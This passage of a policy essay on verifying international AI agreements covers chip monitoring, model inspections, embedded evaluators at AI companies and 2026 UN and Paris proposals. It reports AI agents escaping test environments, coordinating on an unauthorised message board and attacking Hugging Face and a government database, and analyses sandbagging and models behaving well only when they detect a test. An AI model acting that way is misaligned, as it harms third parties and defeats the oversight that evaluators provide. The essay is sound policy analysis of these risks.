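2. The developer sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, then run the agreed tests.
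4. The two governments receive the result, and neither gets to see the data.

If this worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off between transparency and security for declared runs. It may be possible to get close, but there are several difficulties.

A monitor can learn more from a series of yes-or-no answers than from any single one. If it could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the range of possible sizes for a run about a thousandfold. Negotiators can prevent that by fixing the questions in advance. But even a fixed question, asked every week about 20 data centres, produces 1,040 answers a year, and the pattern may show when a laboratory is busy. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks. Nobody has shown that the same methods would work across a whole treaty against a determined government.

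The system also checks only the hardware it monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes undeclared computing from its scope. Even if the system correctly showed that every declared run was legal, a secret data centre could still exist, so governments would still need the chip inventory and their own intelligence.

Both countries would have to trust the equipment too. Harack and colleagues say no one can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with on-chip security. Cankaya's plan, in which each side repeats the work on its own trusted computers, avoids some of these problems, but those computers have to handle the other side's secrets. Because the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to spy, a government might reasonably ask who else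 had access to the neutral data centre.

A bare answer is also much better for reassuring governments than for supporting an accusation. If the system reports that a run broke the rules, the accused government can blame a software fault, and other countries would have no evidence to examine because the system is designed to hide it. The FBI had the same trouble convincing outsiders when it blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. An agreement would therefore need to let inspectors see more in disputed cases, under rules of managed access. Negotiators would again have to argue about how much more, but only for those few cases.

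For these reasons, Daley expects filtering to slow the cycle of suspicion without ending it. He also wants the two countries to test monitoring systems together, using agreed assumptions about how a country might cheat, before their negotiating positions harden. The scientists who developed the test-ban treaty's sensor network did this for two decades before governments adopted their ideas. Daley says an AI version would need short cycles of testing and revision, which could begin with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chip makers and independent researchers.

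## Inspecting AI models and their developers

Hardware records could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size, but not what the finished model can do. If an agreement banned particular abilities or required safeguards, inspectors would also have to examine the models and their developers.

### What inspectors would check

Inspectors might need to establish what a model can do, how its developer builds and guards it, and whether the model they tested is the one in use.

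| What to check | Evidence | Access needed | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Exams, long practical tasks, experts' attempts to get dangerous help | The running model, preferably before release | Unreleased abilities and the timing of releases |
| How the developer builds and guards it | Training records, monitoring logs, security tests, interviews | Internal systems, documents and staff | Training methods, use of compute, weak points in security |
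| Whether the tested model is the one in use | A digital fingerprint of the model, records of what runs where | The servers that answer users, and their settings | Customers' data and how the service works |

Of all the ways to inspect a model, outsiders have the most experience with testing its abilities. Since GPT-4, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. The tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking, planning laboratory work, and completing long tasks without supervision. Much of this testing requires only a way to give the model tasks, so the company reveals little about how it made the model. But the testers learn what an unreleased model can do and roughly when it will be released.

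The results of tests on AI models are hard to interpret. Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests that AI companies had published and found that automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could clearly interpret only the results from these questions, because the companies published too little about their other tests. A high score on a virology exam does not show that a model could guide a beginner through the laboratory work, and a low score does not prove that a model is safe, since the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Harack and colleagues also list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could, among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models.

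Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger then depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. The article cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the point at which outsiders usually test models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies.

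Checking a developer's practices takes much deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors interview staff and examine the inner workings of models, training processes, how a company allocates its compute, and records of its decisions. Training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, and weaknesses in its security are also dangerous to reveal. A staff member at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of them would have been very useful to a thief until the company fixed them.

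Checking that a company is using the model that inspectors tested is partly a solved problem. A computer can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from the file that contains a model, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. Harack and colleagues include fingerprints and a registry of models among the possible tools for verification. But a company can change the instructions, filters and other software used with a model without touching the file. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A matching fingerprint also cannot show that the company has no other model running elsewhere, so inspectors would still need compute records.

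### Comparison with biology and cyberspace

AI models, like biotechnology, can use the same ability for permitted and banned purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker break in. Inspectors would often have to judge what a developer intends, who can use the model and what safeguards it has, much as the biological weapons inspectors would have had to ask what a fermenter was for.

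As with cyber weapons, inspectors have very little to count. A country that scraps a missile can show the pieces, but a model is a file that is easy to copy, so nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy.

Because models are easy to copy, inspectors can also run an exact copy thousands of times on the developer's premises without interrupting its work, which neither of the older cases allows. But a copy of a frontier model is even more sensitive than the microbial samples that the draft biological protocol put off limits, since anyone who steals it has the whole product.

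Another difference from most weapons is that private companies hold the leading models. A government that signed an agreement would have to persuade or compel these companies to admit inspectors. Chemical companies were in a similar position, and their experience with safety inspectors helped negotiators write rules the companies could accept. Several AI companies have begun to gain similar experience by admitting outside evaluators, though no treaty requires it.

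### Evaluators inside the companies

This access has expanded quickly. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's own assessment. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw "chains of thought", the working that a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

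The terms still favoured the companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Its six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes'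 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

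| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Internal tools, on "employee-like" terms | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and transcripts |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
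| What the evaluator can reveal about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. One assessor, Apollo Research, cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

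Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

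The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction on Transluce, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but the public won't.

### What the access has produced

These arrangements test managed access in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the first detailed results, from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing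 what they covered.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had also said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

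The practice visits for the biological protocol mainly showed that hosts could protect their secrets. METR's reviews also show that evaluators who depend on a company for access can still disagree with it in public. However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them, so the reviews' value depends heavily on whether readers trust METR.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss a government supervisor.

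Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced terms that removed the veto, and METR's later reviews weaken the charge of dependence. The objection about authority still holds. Anthropic has tolerated some unwelcome findings, but none that would have forced it to withdraw a profitable model, which would be a much harder test.

An evaluator can also leak confidential information. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. An international verification body with access to companies in several countries would probably be a more attractive target for spies than METR.

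### When a model suspects a test

Deep access does not guarantee a meaningful test result, because a model may suspect it is being tested. Apollo Research names this "evaluation awareness" as one of the main limits of testing a finished model. In earlier work with OpenAI, it found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

Inspectors want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use. Good behaviour during an inspection is weaker evidence of this if the model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

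Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can usually detect that it is being tested, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe one passes 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2 per cent. Now suppose an unsafe model detects the test 90 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, but otherwise still passes 20 per cent of the time. It will then pass 92 per cent of the time overall, so a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 9.3 per cent.

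An AI model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour as a result, so assuming that it will is close to assuming the worst case. If the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work, it might behave the same way in both settings. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects an inspection is unlikely to be safer without one.

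Inspecting a factory at short notice stops it from preparing, but short notice does not help if an AI model can recognise the inspection itself. Inspectors can instead give more weight to evidence from a model's ordinary work. At OpenAI, for example, METR will study records from training, and Apollo Research will investigate whether models have tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. Model fingerprints and tests of a company's security also do not depend on how a model behaves when questioned.

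But records of training and internal work contain far more secrets than a model's test answers do. Because models can detect when they are being tested, those answers are less valuable as evidence, even though they are what companies can most safely share. This worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

### Proposals for regular audits

Brundage and colleagues want to turn these individual arrangements into a profession. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with relevant standards, and they would examine the whole company because a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public.

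Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence readers can place in them. At the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this as the best current practice. At the second level, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and the embedded evaluators seem to be a step towards it. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

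They also suggest ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Insurers and government buyers could require audits, which would make it costly for a company to dismiss its auditor. These measures would answer much of Gyges's complaint, but unless the law required audits, a company could still avoid them by giving up the customers who insisted on one.

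### Why a rival's inspectors are different

Anthropic's consent to inspection by METR is weak evidence of whether the United States or China would admit the other's inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an inspection threatens a state when the other side can use what it learns. METR does not build competing models or have a military. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers because it might help other developers, and a rival government could pass the same evidence to developers in its own country.

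The companies also have more control over their evaluators than a state would have over a rival's inspectors. They can agree on confidentiality terms with evaluators, and a nonprofit that broke those terms would probably lose its access at every company. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. The IAEA also lets governments reject individual inspectors, but a body that the inspected company had picked and could dismiss would not reassure a rival state.

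A company also cannot consent to inspection on behalf of its government, which might forbid it to admit foreign inspectors, especially if the armed forces used its models. A rival government would probably most want to inspect those models. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree.

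Anthropic has worked with government testers from both the United States and Britain, which is closer to international inspection. But those two countries are allies, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union when they agreed in 1989 to hold trial chemical weapons inspections on each other. Similar trials for AI could start with an older model whose secrets had lost most of their value, so that each side could find out what the other's inspectors learned beyond what they were sent to check.

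## Proposals for an international AI body in 2026

In September 2026 a group of governments asked the rest of the UN to consider an institution that could one day take part in such checks. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

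The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, they want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

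The leaders wrote only that the new body should "enable verification", although Stanciuc's news report says the body would verify compliance. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors, or agreeing on methods that governments would then use on each other or on their own companies.

The proposed tasks also differ in difficulty. A body can write standards without entering a laboratory, but verification raises the same problems of access and secrecy that inspectors have faced since 1946. Convening states is harder than it sounds, because someone must first establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer will usually know before anyone else. If members had to vote on this, the developer's home government could lobby against the meeting. An agreed test that triggered the meeting automatically would avoid the vote, but it would depend on developers running the test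 honestly and publishing the result.

### The Security Council session

Two days after the launch, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel had just published details of the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. It also reports that, on the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

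France chaired the UN Security Council session on AI, and its foreign minister urged governments to build a global mechanism for governing AI through the UN, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

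In 1946 the United States, which led in atomic technology, proposed international control of it, and the Soviet Union refused. In 2026 the American government opposes a global AI body and the Chinese government says it favours one. Nobody has tested how much oversight China would accept. As long as the United States refuses, China can support global governance without saying which of its data centres inspectors could enter. Stalin approved the phrase "special inspection bodies" in 1946 while racing to build a bomb, so general support for oversight is weak evidence of what a government would agree to in a treaty.

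РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a Russian-language agency report, summarises a speech in which Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, argued that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to protect their lead in AI. He wanted existing forums to handle the subject. AI-assisted cyberattacks would go to the UN's new Global Mechanism, and military uses to an expert group in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which had agreed on a report by consensus earlier that month. He said any wider talks should be among governments and by consensus, each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control, and every country should have fair access to the technology.

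Repkin's complaint about representation is reasonable, since Africa, Asia and Latin America have few seats on the Council. But his remedy would put the subject in forums where any government can hold up agreement, and one of those forums has no authority to investigate anything.

The company executives who spoke wanted more international cooperation than the American government did. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for prompt, accurate incident reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states assess and verify frontier capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

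Amodei's example would probably attract wide support, because nearly every government has already renounced biological weapons. But it would be much harder to verify, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen.

In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) replied the next day on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. He welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

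### Paris and the G20

France and Britain had not signed the September call, but both governments were working on agreements of their own. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and has far fewer members than the UN. It works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so it could endorse a verification body but would have to create it outside the G20.

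On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were new, while the other five governments had also signed the September call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

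The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards, oversee compliance and handle enforcement. Independent evaluation is to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without giving its evaluators any more access than they already have. The declaration creates no international body, and its signatories agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

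The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It contains no shared limits on risk, so France, Britain and Japan joined a weaker text than the one they had not joined in September. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, still did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either.

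### Three designs

The Center on International Cooperation sees AI diplomacy taking place at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to everyone. Each could lead to a different kind of verification body.

| Design | Main obstacles | Obstacles it avoids or reduces | What it could do first |
|---|---|---|---|
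| A universal UN agency | American opposition, consensus rules, and disputes over access to technology | Complaints that a few rich countries write the rules | Set standards and collect incident reports |
| A US–China arrangement | Fear of espionage by the main rival, and either side's power to leave | Demands from nearly 200 other governments | Exchange warnings about incidents |
| A coalition that others may join | Little authority over American and Chinese developers | The need for agreement from every major power | Make access to its markets depend on safety evidence |

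All three would also struggle to tell permitted AI work from banned work, but governments set up the nuclear and chemical inspectorates despite the same difficulty.

#### A universal agency

The UN has already built some institutions that could grow into an agency. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. The General Assembly has also created an independent scientific panel. In a UN session transcript, a co-chair recalls that Secretary-General Guterres stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

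The scientific panel's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that an agency without a right of inspection could still gather what companies and victims disclosed, establish the facts as far as possible and publish them. It would know little about incidents that nobody reported, but governments would at least be discussing the same account of those it covered.

A new agency could start small, as the IAEA did. At first it might offer only standards and help for countries without their own evaluators, then gain stronger powers after a disaster. But the IAEA took decades to gain its wider powers, and AI developers are unlikely to delay their work that long.

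American opposition is the largest obstacle. The General Assembly could adopt a treaty by majority vote, but inspectors could not enter most of the leading companies unless the United States joined. If the treaty required American and Chinese ratification, either country could leave the agency waiting for its treaty to take effect, as the test-ban organisation still is. Even a working agency would depend on the Security Council for binding penalties, which the United States and China could each veto.

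Developing countries would also want something in return for supporting controls. The September signatories promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and Repkin demanded fair access for the global South. The IAEA offers countries nuclear technology in exchange for inspection, and an AI agency could similarly offer computing time, training or help in testing models, which would cost the leading countries fairly little. Demands for the most advanced chips or copies of frontier models would be much harder to meet, because suppliers would think that sharing these spread the capability they wanted to control. A similar dispute over export controls damaged the biological weapons talks.

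#### A US–China arrangement

An agreement between the United States and China would not need a formula for board seats or a list of required ratifications, and it would cover much of the AI development that matters. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two countries as the dominant players in AI development and reports that they remain divided over whether it needs global guardrails. Their incident deal shows that they can still agree on some arrangements.

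Incident warnings are a sensible place for rivals to begin because each side chooses what to reveal. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", which did not require either side to show the other its missiles. A few weeks later, they gave up on inspections for a complete test ban.

A warning channel would be most useful when an AI system attacked something without orders. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, much as OpenAI's agents got into the Australian database. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the company's servers and conclude that the US government was behind it. A prompt warning from the US that the company had lost control of its agents could prevent retaliation.

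The warning would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident, and the evidence of a real accident would be in the company's own logs. The two countries would then face the old trade-off between verification and secrecy, because the logs that could clear the American government might also reveal how the company trains and monitors its models. A channel for exchanging warnings is therefore only a small step towards verification, though it could give both governments a reason to agree on what evidence they would show each other after an accident.

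Going further than the incident deal would mean letting a rival's inspectors, or someone the rival accepts, examine chips or models. The deal avoids that problem but doesn't make it easier to solve. Either government could also end the deal if relations worsened, as Russia stopped inspections under New START.

Other countries would have no say in a bilateral system, but they might still prefer it to leaving both superpowers unrestrained. If the system worked, it could later open to outsiders, as the one between Brazil and Argentina did to the IAEA.

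#### A coalition that others may join

The most detailed design for a coalition comes from IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes requiring each developer to show its own country's authorities that its systems would not cross agreed red lines. An international body would coordinate those authorities. Over time it could also set standards for the methods used to verify that each country was enforcing the rules. Countries could bar noncompliant developers from their markets.

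This arrangement keeps foreign inspectors out of most laboratories. An American agency would inspect American companies and a Chinese agency Chinese ones, and the international body would mainly check how well each agency did its work. That lowers the risk of espionage, but a government may go easy on a company it sees as vital to its economy or its army. The United States let its western European allies inspect their own nuclear plants in the 1950s, but a rival government would want to see at least some of the evidence behind a certificate. Negotiators would then have to argue about managed access again.

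A coalition could use access to its markets to bring in developers whose governments refuse to join. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it from coalition countries. It would probably accept outside tests that cost $1 billion, but it would probably leave those markets to avoid a rule that delayed its newest model everywhere and cost it $40 billion in sales. The threat of losing market access is therefore strong enough to support testing and reporting, but much weaker as a way to slow development. It also has no effect on a model that a company or an army never sells.

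A coalition might have some influence over hardware too. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, and it is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips. In principle, the Dutch government could require ASML's customers to register the chips they produce. Doing so against American or Chinese wishes would be a serious step, and nothing in either text suggests that the Dutch government is considering it.

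A coalition can start without permission from governments outside it, and those governments can join once they see how it works, as Britain, France and Japan might yet do with the September proposal. The danger is that it inspects efficiently but covers only countries that nobody is worried about. The market sanction makes this less likely for AI, because American and Chinese companies want customers abroad.

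The designs are compatible. A coalition could develop testing methods while the United States and China exchanged incident reports, and a UN agency might later take over standards that had already worked. Starting with the coalition and the bilateral channel seems more promising than waiting for a universal treaty, because they can begin without first overcoming American opposition to global governance.

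### The dispute over the atomic analogy

Most of these proposals draw on the IAEA, but sceptics have good reasons to distrust the comparison. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, but once a developer publicly releases an AI model, no agency can recall the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk, though they also wanted to preserve the benefits of openly released models.

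Supporters of a body reply that inspectors could monitor chips instead. This would work for the largest training runs, at least until developers can get the same result with far fewer chips, but not for models that are already public. An agency could therefore delay the spread of a new capability and give governments time to prepare, but it could not prevent that spread permanently. The nuclear regime has not stopped proliferation completely either, since North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb, but its inspectors never had to control weapons that anyone could download, as anyone can with public AI models.

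A second complaint is that a nuclear weapon has one main use, while a frontier model can write software, teach chemistry and plan a cyberattack, so controls that suit weapons would be absurd for most of what people do with AI. Repkin made a version of this argument when he said it was counterproductive to look at AI only in terms of risk. But the same was true of nuclear power in the 1950s, and governments dealt with it by having one agency both promote reactors and inspect them. AI's many uses make it harder to define what counts as a violation.

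The comparison with the IAEA also makes agreement look easier than it is likely to be. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers, as the IAEA does, would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya but not the United States or China. To be useful, it would have to inspect the strongest states, as the OPCW does, and governments took more than a decade to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW.

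The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme of 1946 matches the technical problem more closely. Under it, an international authority would have owned the dangerous nuclear plants. The AI equivalent would be an authority that owned the largest data centres and trained the most advanced models itself. Inspectors could then treat any other large training run as a violation, without examining its purpose. But companies have already built the data centres, and it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government handing them over.

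### What has changed since 1946

The United States and China both already have advanced AI, whereas in 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. This should make an international AI body more likely, because the two countries could open similar sites to each other in turn, and neither would have to accept a freeze that left it without the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe could imagine the atomic talks succeeding if the two sides had been equal.

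Similar strength makes a fair deal easier to design, but a close race can also make each side less willing to stop, especially if both governments think a small lead could become permanent. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI research.

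Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but private companies developed most of today's frontier models, which probably improves the prospects for an international body a little. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted outside evaluators and told the Security Council that they want common standards, and OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic both signed the employees' statement. The chemical industry's support made a real difference to the treaty on chemical weapons. But Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Declaration, and a company may support standards partly because it hopes they will burden its competitors. Repkin insists on talks among governments, which would exclude the companies even though they hold most of the evidence that inspectors would need.

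The money at stake probably makes a body with the power to stop development less likely. Baruch had almost no civilian atomic industry to worry about. A pause in AI would cost companies and their investors enormous sums, and Kratsios has rejected the case for one. Commercial interests could, however, make a body that only tests and certifies models more likely. A company that sells in dozens of countries might prefer one accepted set of tests to dozens of different ones, and IDAIS's market sanction would have no force without a market to lose.

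The speed of change is the hardest of these differences to judge. The IAEA opened about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. If AI efficiency improves at the central estimated rate, the computation needed for a given result would fall about 32-fold over the same period. If negotiators agreed on a computation threshold at the start of such talks, it would be badly out of date by the end.

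Rapid change also produces more frequent warnings. The incidents of July and September gave the Security Council specific events to discuss, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told it that the dangers were "real and imminent". Kratsios heard the same briefing and drew the opposite conclusion about global governance. More incidents may change American policy, but the anthrax letters of 2001 did not change it. On balance, rapid change seems to favour arrangements that governments can revise quickly over a new treaty. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the employees' statement that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved.
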